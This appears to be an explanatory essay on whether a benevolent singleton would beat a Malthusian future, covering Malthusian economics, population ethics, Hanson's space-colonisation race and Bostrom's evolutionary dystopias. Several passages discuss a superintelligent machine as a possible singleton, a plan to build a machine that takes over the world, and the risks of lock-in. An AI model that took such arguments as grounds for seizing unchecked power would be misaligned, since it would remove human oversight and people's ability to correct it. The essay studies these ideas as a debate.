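# Whether a Benevolent Singleton Would Be Better Than a Malthusian Future

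## What is being compared

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A Malthusian future is a long-run state in which population keeps growing until the typical person earns roughly enough for the population to replace itself, regardless of technology. For about twenty years, a small group of philosophers, economists and essayists has argued over which would be the better outcome for civilisation, assuming the singleton is benevolent.

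Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who brought the word "singleton" into the debate, thinks a benevolent singleton would be far better than a Malthusian future. So do Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that lives at subsistence can be well worth living, and he fears what a world government would become, though he has granted that a singleton of one's own choosing might be desirable. The two sides often seem to be answering different questions, partly because "singleton" and "Malthusian future" are both less precise than they seem.

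### What a singleton is

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. His singleton must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it must have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

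Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, so a singleton need not be a government. All advanced cultures might also come to hold the same values, and he counts those values and everyone who holds them as one agency in a broad sense. Another example is a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can check on each other, the remaining outsiders gain by joining, and the code becomes universal without conquest.

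These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party acts sensibly from its own point of view but everyone ends up worse off. Bostrom thinks that without this ability, evolution could lead civilisation to a terrible outcome. A reader called Russell, commenting under Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Singletons rule OK*, objected that if a shared moral code is enough, we already live in a singleton. But Bostrom requires a code prescriptive enough to make world society as a whole behave in a coordinated, goal-directed way, and our current norms did not stop several states from building nuclear arsenals. The boundary is still vague, and some people who say they oppose a singleton would accept one of the looser kinds.

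Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, so the comparison depends heavily on what "benevolent" means. People use the word in at least three senses.

Some use "benevolent" to mean that the singleton shares our values. In *Earth a status report*, a blog post replying to Alexander, Hanson takes him to want an artificial intelligence that rules and keeps present human values in force for good. Hanson objects that Alexander has not said how specific those values should be. Presumably nobody wants to freeze our taste in clothes, and a bare wish to reproduce would survive competition anyway, so Alexander must have something in between in mind. Hanson imagines descendants who communicate by text, stop talking aloud, and mostly lose interest in music while enjoying other arts. He would not call that a terrible future, but a singleton built to preserve our values might have to prevent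 it.

Benevolence can also mean pursuing the impartial good, in which the welfare of everyone affected counts equally, whether or not they resemble us. A singleton with this aim could let music disappear without regret, and could do things that most living people would hate if that increased overall welfare.

In the most modest sense, a benevolent singleton enforces a few rules and otherwise leaves people alone. Bostrom describes a "subtle enforcer" that guarantees security, performs some minimal tasks of government and is almost undetectable in daily life. In *Singletons rule OK*, Yudkowsky similarly has in mind a power that would not kill or starve anyone, or tell them how to live. He wants it to provide, among other things, a central system of property rights. *Singleton*, an online essay on the risks and benefits of world government, sets a low standard because moral systems differ on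 the ideal government, but a democratic singleton ranks higher than a despotic one in nearly all of them.

A singleton this modest need not prevent a Malthusian future. If it protects property and punishes violence but leaves reproduction free, population can grow under its rule until incomes fall to subsistence. Whether the two futures are alternatives therefore depends on which rules the singleton enforces.

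### The Malthusian model

Thomas Robert Malthus described the mechanism in *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). *The determinants of income in a Malthusian equilibrium* (2011) gives the standard account. Higher income per person brings more births and fewer deaths, so population rises. Each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before, so income per person gradually falls back to where it started.

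A small model makes this exact. Let income per head be

w = A(R/N)^a

where A is the level of technology, R the stock of resources such as land, N the population, and a is a number between 0 and 1 for how sharply crowding lowers income. Let s be subsistence, the income at which a population just replaces itself. N grows while w is above s and shrinks while w is below it, so it settles where the two are equal:

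N = R(A/s)^(1/a)

If R = 100, s = 1, a = 0.5 and the technology level A is 1, the population settles at 100, with each person earning 1. If A then doubles, those 100 people at first earn 2 each. As the population grows, income per person falls to about 1.4 at 200 people and returns to 1 at 400, where growth stops.

In the long run, income per person depends only on s, while A and R affect the size of the population. Anything that lowers births at a given income, such as late marriage or a law, raises s. In this model, doubling s permanently doubles income per person but cuts the population to a quarter and total output to a half. A singleton's population policy would work by changing s.

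"Subsistence" here means the income at which a population stops growing, although the word suggests starvation. England's population was constant in the mid-seventeenth century, so its people were by definition at subsistence, yet *The determinants of income in a Malthusian equilibrium* notes that even unskilled farm labourers, the poorest workers, earned well above the biological minimum of about 1,500 calories a day. *The Malthusian trap*, a short introduction to the subject, points out that Malthus himself allowed in his second edition that subsistence income differs between countries. The model relates population to income but does not specify how comfortable people are at subsistence.

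Economic historians dispute how well the Malthusian model fits the past. Gregory Clark, in the draft chapter *The Logic of the Malthusian*, derives the model from three simple assumptions and concludes that the average person in the farming economies of 1800 lived, if anything, worse than our remote ancestors. Angus Maddison's widely used estimates instead show income per person in western Europe rising from $450 in the year 1 to $1,232 in 1820 (in 1990 dollars). Clark dismisses these estimates as inconsistent with Malthusian logic. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, called this "more evangelical than empirical", and he seems right, since one cannot test a theory after discarding the data that disagree with it. But Maddison's early figures are partly guesswork, so rejecting Clark's account because of them would not settle much.

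There is better evidence that crowding lowers wages in the short run. The economist Bryan Caplan, who calls the model deeply flawed in *Malthusian Myopia*, grants that living standards in England roughly doubled after repeated plagues had halved the population. That is a larger effect than in the example above, where halving the population raises income by about 40 percent. A doubling would require a = 1, which would mean that the missing half of the workforce had added nothing to total output, so something besides the smaller population may also have raised living standards.

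The historian Bret Devereaux makes a different objection in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*. He accepts the Malthusian logic but doubts that history ever ran long enough for it to take effect. Farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago, pre-industrial populations grew slowly, and a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually arrived before they reached the limit the land could support. Comfort could also rise while the grain ration stayed flat. Someone eating three thousand calories a day in a house with a tiled roof, decent pottery and water from an aqueduct lives differently from someone eating the same amount in a mud hut by a well, though the two lives are identical in the simplest version of the model.

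Devereaux also thinks the future looks un-Malthusian. Birth rates have fallen in practically every society that has grown rich and educated, and world population should peak at around 10.5 billion later this century. Here, however, the time scale works against him. The future at issue may last for millions of years, and Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the reason for expecting the old pattern to return. If there is any limit to the wealth one can get from fixed resources, income per head must eventually stop growing. Population growth could then bring it down to subsistence, and the modern era would turn out to have been a brief interlude. (Assadi's own subject is broader. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives it in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and he is careful not to define such a future as bad. It need not be a poor one either.)

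Low birth rates do not obviously refute this. People differ in how much they want children, and if the difference is heritable, those who want more will in time make up more of the population. But "in time" may be very long, and the argument has other gaps. In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* the computer engineer Wei Dai listed six ways in which the average standard of living might stay well above subsistence:

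- a singleton controls population everywhere
- strong defences let nations limit their own numbers and keep others out
- nations that spend on machines instead of people outcompete those that breed
- economic growth turns out to have no physical limit
- cultural ideas keep diverting people's effort away from having children
- disease, war or other disasters regularly thin the population

Only one of the six routes requires a singleton. A multipolar world, one with several independent powers at the top, might therefore escape the Malthusian trap too, though Hanson doubted some of the routes. He replied that strong defences would keep the careful nations rich but would not help the typical person in the world as a whole.

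Hanson added that his forecast is mostly about median income, so a Malthusian future in his sense could include some very rich people. If one owner received half the world's income and everyone else lived at subsistence, average income would be about twice subsistence, but the median would still be at subsistence.

### Poor lives and many lives

Low income does not by itself mean low welfare. Hanson argues in *Earth a status report* that competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years, and that the lives of creatures with brains, including about a hundred billion humans, seem on average to have been worth living. Most of those humans were poor. His claim that their lives were worth living is closer to a judgement than the observation he presents it as, and he acknowledges that anti-natalists draw the opposite conclusion from the same record. Surveys of happiness at low incomes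 help somewhat, but there are none for most of human history.

Even if we knew how good each life was, we would still have to decide how to compare a small rich population with a large poor one. Two simple options are to rank them by total welfare (the total view) or by welfare per person (the average view).

Suppose a small world has 1 billion people at welfare 100 and a crowded world has 200 billion people at welfare 1, where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. These figures, like all the welfare numbers below, are only illustrations. Total welfare is 100 billion in the small world and 200 billion in the crowded one, so the crowded world is twice as good on the total view. On the average view it is far worse, at 1 against 100. If each life in the crowded world were only about one point worse, at −0.1, its total would be −20 billion. The small world would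 then be better on both views, and the crowded world would be worse than an empty universe on the total view.

Both views have uncomfortable implications. The total view leads to what Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called the repugnant conclusion, that for any world of equally and immensely happy people, a sufficiently populous world of lives barely worth living would be better. Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, recounts how, after philosophers had spent decades trying to escape this conclusion, William MacAskill and more than two dozen others announced in 2021 that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of the field. MacAskill has since written that a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. He accepts the repugnant conclusion because he considers its premises close to indisputable. Hyde, a hostile critic, replies that this is what makes the result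 a paradox, and that it is no reason to be less troubled by it. The average view also has absurd implications. It ranks a single person at welfare 101 above a billion people at 100, and it counts adding a happy life at welfare 50 to either population as a loss.

Some of the disagreement about singletons may come from the difference between the total and average views. Carl Shulman, a researcher commenting on *Singletons rule OK*, thought that Hanson leaned towards the total view and Yudkowsky towards the average. Hanson replied that he had not been trying to lay out a moral position.

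However, the total view does not always favour letting population grow until income falls to subsistence. In the earlier model, after the invention, A = 2 and a population held at income w numbers 400/w². If a life's welfare is its income minus z, where z is the income at which life is neutral, we can compare growth to subsistence with a policy that holds income at 1.5.

| | People | Total welfare if z = 0.25 | Total welfare if z = 0.75 |
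|---|---|---|---|
| Income at subsistence (1) | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Income held at 1.5 | about 178 | about 222 | about 133 |

The crowded world has the larger total when subsistence is well above neutral, but the population policy wins on the total view as well when subsistence is only a little above neutral. So people who agree about ethics can still disagree about the Malthusian future because they picture a life at subsistence differently. The same table applies to a singleton that pursued the impartial good on the total view. With the lower value of z, it would deliberately fill the world with poor people.

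### Three questions in one

"Would a benevolent singleton be better?" can be a question about the final outcome, the risk of aiming for it, or the process of getting there. Hanson gives a different answer to each.

In a 2008 comment under *Singletons rule OK*, Hanson conceded that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind it was. In *Earth a status report*, he said that if we could easily and reliably create a god to manage a utopia, maybe we should. If the singleton is assumed to be benevolent, the disagreement is smaller than the tone of the argument suggests. The remaining disagreement is about what "benevolent" means and whether to compare total or average welfare.

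Benevolence is not given, though, and a singleton might turn out badly. Let B be the value of a benevolent singleton, T the value of a bad one and M the value of the Malthusian future that would otherwise come about. If the singleton is benevolent with probability p, trying for it is worth pB + (1 − p)T. Setting this equal to M gives the break-even probability:

p = (M − T)/(B − T)

With B = 100, M = 20 and T = −50, p is about 0.47, so the odds of benevolence should be nearly even before anyone tries to create a singleton. If a bad singleton is worth nothing (T = 0), a chance of 0.2 is enough.

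Bostrom worries about T because a singleton stakes everything on one regime, and a bad one might last forever. When a single state goes wrong today, its rivals overtake or invade it, its people emigrate, better technology leaks in from abroad, and happier countries serve as models for reformers. None of this can happen to a singleton, because nothing exists outside it. With good enough surveillance and mind control, internal revolt might become impossible too. A situation that can hardly be reversed once it arrives is called lock-in. Lock-in also affects the meaning of p. A commenter named Chris told Yudkowsky that a tyrant would eventually seize control of any singleton, so p has to be the chance that the singleton is benevolent and stays that way.

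Hanson's condition for taking the gamble is that every alternative be worth close to nothing in the long term. This is right if a bad singleton is also worth nothing, because the break-even chance p then falls towards zero along with M. But if a bad singleton is worth −50 (T = −50), p is still one in three when the alternative is worthless (M = 0). Someone who expects tyranny to be worse than extinction should therefore need more persuading than Hanson to take the gamble.

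The break-even chance, p, also depends on ethics. With the populations of the earlier example, the total view gives an M of 200 against a B of 100, so p is above 1 and even certain success would not justify the attempt. On the average view, M is 1, and p is 0.34 if T is −50 but only 0.01 if T is 0. Two people who agree on every fact about the future could therefore still calculate values of p at opposite ends of this range.

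M, too, covers more than one outcome. It stands for whatever would happen without a singleton, which, by Wei Dai's list, might be more pleasant than a Malthusian future. Every such possibility raises M, and so raises the odds that a supporter of the singleton has to offer.

The last thing to compare is how much would be lost in creating a singleton. In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson (2008) warned that people who expect a fight for everything can bring one about, since each side then has reason to stop cooperating and put all its resources into winning. He told Yudkowsky that a plan to build a machine that takes over the world sounded like a declaration of total war on everyone else, a description Yudkowsky rejected. Both were picturing a singleton that arrives through a sudden lead in technology. Much less would presumably be lost if the singleton were a moral code that spread because people gained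 by adopting it.

If the transition to a singleton reduces the value of the outcome by C, whether or not the singleton turns out well, the break-even probability becomes (M − T + C)/(B − T). A loss of 10 raises the 0.47 above to 0.53. Bostrom accepts that creating a singleton by force in a world of strong rivals would be dangerous, but he adds that trying to prevent one could also be harmful and risky in some situations. In those cases, the loss from prevention is subtracted from M, which lowers the break-even probability.

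## The race to colonise space

A population confined to one planet soon reaches the limit on resources that the Malthusian model requires. Space moves that limit very far away, but *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) gives a reason to expect living standards to fall even while there are empty stars to settle. In Hanson's model, the unowned matter and energy of space are a commons, and the settlers at the front of the expansion only just replace themselves, although untouched resources lie ahead of them.

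Hanson wrote the paper to explain why we see no aliens. He thought astronomers had been relying on intuition to predict what advanced societies would do, and he wanted to derive those predictions from economics. The same model can describe our own descendants, and Yudkowsky later used it against him in their argument over singletons. The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. In March 1999 Hanson said that *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit it, and nine years later he was still citing it as a working paper.

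### Why the fastest settlers take the lead

Hanson pictures space as a desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which then launches seeds of its own. Colonists choose which oases to land at, how long to stay and how many seeds to send. They also choose how far and how fast each seed flies and how "hard" it is, meaning how well it survives the journey. Faster and harder seeds take more resources, so a colony can send fewer of them.

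The main assumptions are:

- colonists differ in their values, or their values mutate, and each colony acts independently
- technology has stopped improving, and everyone has the same technology
- oases are alike and evenly spread, and a seed flies much farther than the gap between neighbours
- nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first keeps the place
- the expansion has lasted long enough for selection to determine who is at the front

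The central quantity is the number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver alive to the next round of oases:

G = R/(C × A)

Here R is what the colony can spend on seeds by the launch date, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight. (The letters are Hanson's and are unrelated to those of the Malthusian model.) R rises with the time spent at the oasis, and A rises with the distance flown. If x is the length of a flight and T the time from one landing to the next, the colonists who stay at the front are those whose choices

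maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

Suppose G stayed above 1 at the front, so that each colony founded more than one successor. Some colonists could then launch a little earlier, accept fewer survivors, and pull ahead without dying out. Their descendants would become the new front. This can continue until G equals 1, when launching any earlier would cause the lineage to die out.

A colony whose resources double every 20 years might launch 1,000 seeds after 100 years, two of which survive a flight of ten light-years at half the speed of light. Its descendants then advance ten light-years every 120 years. A rival colony launches after only 80 years. It sends 500 seeds and only one survives, but its descendants advance ten light-years every 100 years. After 1,200 years, the rival's descendants have travelled 120 light-years and the first colony's only 100.

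If the slower colony had stayed the full 100 years but spent half its wealth on giving its people good lives, it too would have launched 500 seeds and had one survivor. But it would have lost 20 years on every flight, and its seeds would soon have been arriving at oases that the rival already held. Colonists who put more of each system's resources into speed therefore come to dominate the leading edge without needing to attack anyone.

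Hanson's first result is that, at a stable front, an average of only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. This is subsistence in the sense used earlier, where a population just replaces itself. Crowding causes it in Malthus's model, but Hanson's front has no crowding, and colonies there reach subsistence by putting their surplus into speed.

The speed of the front, w, follows from the same reasoning. In simplified notation,

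1/w = 1/v + m/g

where v is the speed of a seed in flight, m the death rate of seeds per light-year and g the yearly growth rate of a colony's resources when it launches. Each extra light-year takes 1/v years to fly. It also kills a fraction m of the seeds, and the colony needs m/g years of growth to make up for them. With seeds at half the speed of light, a death rate of 10 percent per light-year and growth of 5 percent a year, each light-year takes four years, so the front moves at a quarter of the speed of light. If the colonists consumed enough to lower growth to 4 percent, the front would slow to about 22 percent.

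Deaths in flight also strongly favour hardier seeds. If the death rate per light-year is constant, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed for one survivor to its square root. If one survivor takes a trillion ordinary seeds, it takes only a million seeds with half the death rate, or a thousand with a quarter of it. With a constant death rate, colonists at the front also wait to launch until growth at their oasis begins to slow. Hanson infers that settlers with these preferences would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth, which has tended to speed up over history, starts to slow.

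### What the wave leaves behind

Most colonists fall behind sooner or later, through bad luck if nothing else, and most of the colonised universe will eventually lie far behind the front. Hanson describes the choices of these colonists with a second equation:

U(here) = the largest possible value of G × Q × U(there)

U is the value to colonists of having a seed land at a given place and time, and Q is the chance that a surviving seed finds an oasis still empty. A companion equation describes how quickly the oases fill up. Hanson derives from these that later generations fall further behind but grow in number, stay longer at each oasis, and accept poorer oases as the good ones fill up.

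These colonists are infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the wave, but they discount returns that fall behind it, so they see no value in slow projects at home. If launching seeds has slowed the growth of an oasis, the colonists who remain there want to leave as soon as possible.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that support quick growth are used up, while starlight and large masses that take too long to exploit remain. He thought such a wave might already have passed our solar system and left it as an isolated untouched spot. If so, we should find exhausted mines, dead seeds and, at some distance, a front of new colonisation. This would also fit a survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars, which found that less than one percent of any star's light was being intercepted.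 But the survey also fits the simpler view that nobody has ever come, so it lends the model little support.

Hanson calls the absence of slower waves perhaps the model's most serious omission. Settlers with different values and more modest ambitions could follow the first wave and use the resources it had no time to use. In an April 1998 mailing-list message, Hanson wrote that squatters could plausibly follow the pioneers, but that he had not modelled them. How much value the race destroys depends heavily on these later settlers, because the first wave may leave most of the resources behind.

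In the abstract he circulated in March 1998, Hanson also tied the selection effect to the lack of enforceable property rights in empty oases. The paper leaves the case with enforceable rights to future work, but on the mailing list Hanson reasoned that colonisation without property rights already happens at the greatest possible speed, so enforcing them could only slow it down. Presumably, an owner with a secure claim could delay colonising a system and spend more of the previous system's resources on living well.

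"Sooners", settlers who slip ahead of the permitted line, are hard to catch. The resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai thought the enforcers would therefore have to be other colonists in the same area. He also suggested that if whole regions competed with one another, only colonists at the borders would have to race. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said one would need a model to tell.

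### Life at the frontier

Ten years later, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) described what living this way might be like. Hanson looks a million years ahead, to a time when technology has long since stopped improving. He gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants then. The chapter's tone is more confident than this modest claim.

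"Hardscrapple" means tough and without luxuries. Colonists at the edge put almost no resources into comforts when those resources could go into faster growth or faster seeds, and they ignore the long-term state of any oasis they are about to leave. They tolerate losing nearly all their seeds. Colonists who have fallen behind take greater risks, because only an unlikely success could bring them back to the front. Hanson compares the colonists' lives to those of most wild animals and of most people who have lived at subsistence. Yet he thinks they can find value, nobility and happiness in their lives, which seem normal to them.

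Despite competing for space, neighbouring colonists and their descendants may form cooperating "threads" that exclude outsiders and avoid aiming two seeds at the same oasis. Threads that cooperate well waste less and slowly take over more of the colonisation front.

The chapter also revises the picture of the regions behind the front, which could be "lively and full" rather than dead and empty. A group can stay competitive for a long time even if it diverts a tiny fraction of its resources, at oases far from the front, to colonists who give up the race and stay put. Hanson thinks this is likely. These colonists can resist invaders, develop their oasis and resettle the deserted ones nearby. Selection at the front acts only weakly against them, so they could live in almost any way.

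Assadi calls Hanson's earlier scenario "Malthusian space colonization" and suggests that agents with any other use for resources would gradually lose out to agents that only reproduce and claim more space. That may well be true at the frontier. But on the total view, most of the value lies wherever most of the people are. If colonists who stay put fill the interior, their values matter much more than the pioneers' for the comparison with a singleton.

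Hanson declines to say whether this future would be good, writing that he is neither praising it to make it more likely nor criticising it to make it less likely. He can imagine both better and worse worlds, and whether this one attracts or repels him depends on the realistic alternatives. The chapter is therefore a forecast, and anyone who cites it as Hanson's ideal or his warning is adding their own judgement.

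### Are there enough generations?

Hanson says his analysis needs "enough" generations of colonisation, as well as enough variety among colonists and stability in their personalities. There may be too few generations. Growing from a single colony to 10^22 stars takes only about 73 doublings. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online reference work, estimates that probes from Earth could reach at most about 4 × 10^20 stars, which would take only 68 doublings.

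Yudkowsky had made the general point in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* in 2007 that selection can produce large cumulative changes only under demanding conditions. According to a later summary of the post, traits must vary substantially and correlate with differences in fitness. The correlation must last for many generations, because a few dozen rounds of selection would not produce anything like an eye. Offspring must also inherit the traits faithfully, and new variation must keep appearing.

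However, a few dozen rounds can be enough for selection among types that already exist. Suppose one type of colonist multiplies by 2.2 in the time that all the others double. After 73 rounds, its numbers will have grown about 1,000 times as much as theirs, so a type that began as one colonist in a thousand would make up about half of the total. If its advantage per round were 1 percent instead of 10, its numbers relative to the others would only double. The objection therefore holds for small advantages and new adaptations, but not for a ruthless minority that multiplies much faster from the start.

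It may also be better to count generations than doublings, because a wave that moves at a limited speed through three-dimensional space cannot keep doubling its colonies at a steady rate. At the front, the number of generations is the distance covered divided by the length of a flight. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, puts the farthest reachable distance at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years. Covering that distance would take about 150 million generations with flights of 100 light-years, or 47 with flights of 100 million parsecs, the scale of the great voids between galaxies.

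So the objection depends on how far a seed can travel without stopping. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in a single voyage, but Sandberg thinks a small fraction of one solar system would be enough to send probes to every reachable galaxy. In Sandberg's calculations, a probe launched once at half the speed of light gets as far as 1.24 billion parsecs, and one that stops every billion years to regain speed gets 86 percent farther. Even with those stops, there would be very few generations.

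With so few generations, the result depends mostly on what each group starts with. Sandberg finds that if two groups race and each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources takes everything, because it can send probes of the same mass to the same places and use its extra resources to make them faster. Extra resources add less and less speed, though. A civilisation that turned 80 percent of its mass into probes, and the rest into energy for launching them, would launch them at 0.6 times the speed of light. Turning 60 percent into probes would raise the speed to 0.8 times that of light, and turning 28 percent would raise it to 0.96. Once both sides reach the maximum speed that dust and radiation allow, neither can go faster than the other.

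Thus, if the objection holds, colonists would not tend to become ever more ruthless, but they might not be good either. If the richest group at launch were already ruthless, the outcome could be bad even without 150 million further generations.

### Would competition drive out altruism?

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, accepts in *Why might the future be good?* that selection may operate for a very long time but denies that it favours selfishness. He argues that anyone who cares about the distant future has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they want the resources for. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people would be foolish to begin by making a few people happy while a rival who wants only copies of himself expands unchecked, so both should expand first and use their resources for their own goals later.

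Selection has discriminated between altruistic and selfish goals in the past, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals do not reason backwards from distant goals, so evolution had to give them drives that lead directly to survival and reproduction. Parents also cannot pass on their values reliably. Each generation of humans starts with new values, and a foundation meant to last for centuries has to hire its staff from the people alive at the time. If people build organisations or machines that plan far ahead and can copy their values faithfully, neither explanation will apply, and selection should stop discriminating between altruistic and selfish goals.

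It would instead favour patience. Suppose two investors each earn 5 percent a year, but one consumes 2 percent of his wealth annually and the other 1 percent. After a thousand years, the more patient investor's fortune is about 16,000 times as large as the other's. Christiano expects something similar in demography and politics, where those who care most about the far future will have more children for its sake or use their influence to shape it. People concerned mainly with their own near future would gradually lose influence over events.

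This would be good news if people's long-term wishes are kinder than their short-term ones, and Christiano believes they are. He guesses that a world built on humanity's combined long-term preferences would be perhaps 10 times worse than one built on his own, but probably not 1,000 times. He also thinks that altruists would produce most of the value even with 1 percent of the resources. He says these are impressions drawn largely from academics and intellectuals.

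The argument about patience is stronger, but it does not favour any particular long-term goal. A colonist who wants only to reach the farthest galaxy is as patient as any altruist, and Hanson's colonists have infinite patience for investments that keep up with the wave. Competition of this kind preserves whatever mixture of long-term goals it starts with, and the altruists get their share only if they can eventually stop racing.

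One commenter doubted that agents with stable values would survive that long, because they might be less efficient than other designs and so might lose in open competition, even if they could survive as a singleton. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future seemed weak in the long run, unless it first won some irreversible victory. He put the chance that we will manage the transition with our values intact between 50 and 90 percent. This leaves a real case for a singleton, but it concerns the years when people first build such agents rather than the eventual race through space.

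### The price of also creating good lives

In the earlier example, a colony that spent half of its wealth on good lives lost 20 years on every flight. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that it could lose far less. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts almost exactly until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating welfare.

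While they spread, the Eudaimonians only need to carry an instruction to create good lives later. A self-replicating probe already needs vast stores of software, star maps and technical knowledge, so the instruction might add one part in a billion to its data, and the data is only a small part of what the probe has to carry and build. Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow travel by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had covered 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four light-days. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would affect the race far more.

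These are guesses about machines that nobody has designed, but the penalty could be a million times larger and still come to only 10,000 light-years in 10 billion. The argument works only if the race ends, because in an endless universe even the smallest handicap would eventually decide the outcome. The expansion of our universe does set a limit, putting everything beyond about 15 billion light-years out of reach. Shulman adds that copying errors in digital records can be corrected, so the instruction need not mutate as genes do.

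The pressure to burn resources should also ease towards the end, because little territory is left to claim. About half of a sphere's volume lies in the outermost fifth of its radius, so colonists would reach much of the territory late. Shulman grants that the Eudaimonians would initially burn resources for speed too, wherever this left them more to turn into good lives later.

Hanson agreed that a group with a large share of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of the resources that nobody burned. To do so, it would have to compete as hard as everyone else and settle down only after falling too far behind to matter, which he thought would take great foresight and self-control. Another reader asked who would pay to spread happiness through space, and whether the probes themselves might suffer. Shulman thought that donors would more readily support such a project than a swarm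 of pure replicators, and that the probes would have little room for minds because they would be mostly fuel and machinery.

If the two civilisations split the universe evenly and without waste, Shulman estimates that the result could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly. In the gamble described earlier, where a benevolent singleton is worth 100 and a bad one −50, raising the value of the alternative from 20 to 50 raises the break-even chance of benevolence from 0.47 to 0.67. If the Locusts' half contained much suffering, the break-even chance would be lower.

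### If settlers cannot keep what they hold

None of these replies to Hanson requires anyone to enforce claims to empty systems. They are all compatible with whoever arrives first taking the system. But what if a later arrival can seize a settled system?

The argument from too few generations would then fail, because it covers only the generations needed to fill the universe. If settled systems can change hands, competition continues after that. In 2004 Yudkowsky held that selection requires frequent death to free up resources. Perry Metzger replied on a mailing list that death would stay frequent, "especially when less prepared entities meet more prepared ones". Metzger is probably right if conquest is easy, but his reply is weak if holdings are secure.

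Christiano's argument would still partly hold, because altruists could arm themselves as readily as anyone else and patience would help them plan a defence. But an investor who saves for a thousand years gets rich only if nobody robs him, and a colony that must always match its neighbours' weapons can never spend its wealth on what it values, so altruists might keep their share of influence but do very little good with it.

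Shulman's estimate of the losses from slower travel would still hold, since carrying the instruction slows a probe no more in a lawless universe than in a peaceful one. But the benefit would shrink. If each side had to put 90 percent of its resources into defence, the Eudaimonians' half of the universe would be worth 5 instead of 50, and the break-even chance would fall to 0.37. Shulman answers that colonists who feared invasion could at least use up their resources quickly on good lives, giving up projects that need trillions of years.

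Hanson and Sandberg both assume that settled systems would be fairly safe, and there are reasons to think so. Hanson expects travel to use so many resources that even a moderately developed oasis could repel invaders with fewer resources than the invasion took. Sandberg notes that defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, which would leave the invader with a loss. Neither argument covers an attacker who wants the victims gone more than he wants their resources, and Hanson concedes that weapons able to destroy an oasis from a distance might take few resources to build.

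A government could supply the missing security, but only if it acted early. According to Hanson, the crucial period begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing and innovating quickly, it can overtake and punish anyone who breaks the rules. Once its growth slows and enough colonists of different kinds are far enough away, it can no longer threaten or reward those at the front in time to influence them. A singleton meant to protect the cosmic commons would therefore have to exist before the settlers leave. It would also have to let them leave, and Hanson fears that a world government would refuse.

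## Bostrom's two evolutionary dystopias

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues for a singleton without relying on a race through space. He attacks what he calls the Panglossian view, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution has given us minds, language and reason, so we can trust it to keep producing good outcomes.

Bostrom thinks the record is weaker evidence than it looks. If life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, the observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken history of progress, because the failures left nobody to notice them. And even a dependable trend can stop. He describes how this one might stop without any catastrophe, while life goes on becoming more complex and more intelligent. His argument runs roughly as follows:

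- if nothing limits reproduction, a population of minds that can copy themselves grows until income falls to subsistence
- at subsistence, agents that spend resources on anything but growth lose ground to agents that do not
- consciousness, play and friendship may turn out to be expenses of this kind
- no individual, market or country can protect them for long while rivals remain
- a power without rivals could protect them by changing which kinds of agents prosper

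### The outsourcers and the workers

The first of Bostrom's two scenarios, "The Mindless Outsourcers", starts with software copies of human minds, which he calls uploads and Hanson calls ems. Neuroscience gradually makes it possible to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more. An em then has little reason to keep its own arithmetic module when it can rent a better one. The same goes for language, and eventually for deciding how to live, since a certified executive module could scan the em's goals and manage its assets. Ems that keep doing their own thinking are less efficient, and over time they lose out to those that outsource it.

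At the end of this process there may be no one left who is conscious. Companies and states are complex and capable, but we do not usually think they feel anything beyond what their members feel. We also do not think that a surgeon who removes an epileptic module from a brain has harmed the module. A civilisation made entirely of things like these could be far richer and cleverer than ours, but there would be nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

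In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious but have little to enjoy. Our taste for humour, love, games, art and friendship was adaptive in our evolutionary past but may stop being useful. The fittest workers might do dull, repetitive work without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

The two outcomes differ greatly in value. A civilisation without consciousness is worth nothing, while a crowded world of conscious drudges could have enormous positive or negative total value, depending on how their work feels to them. Bostrom does not specify how it feels.

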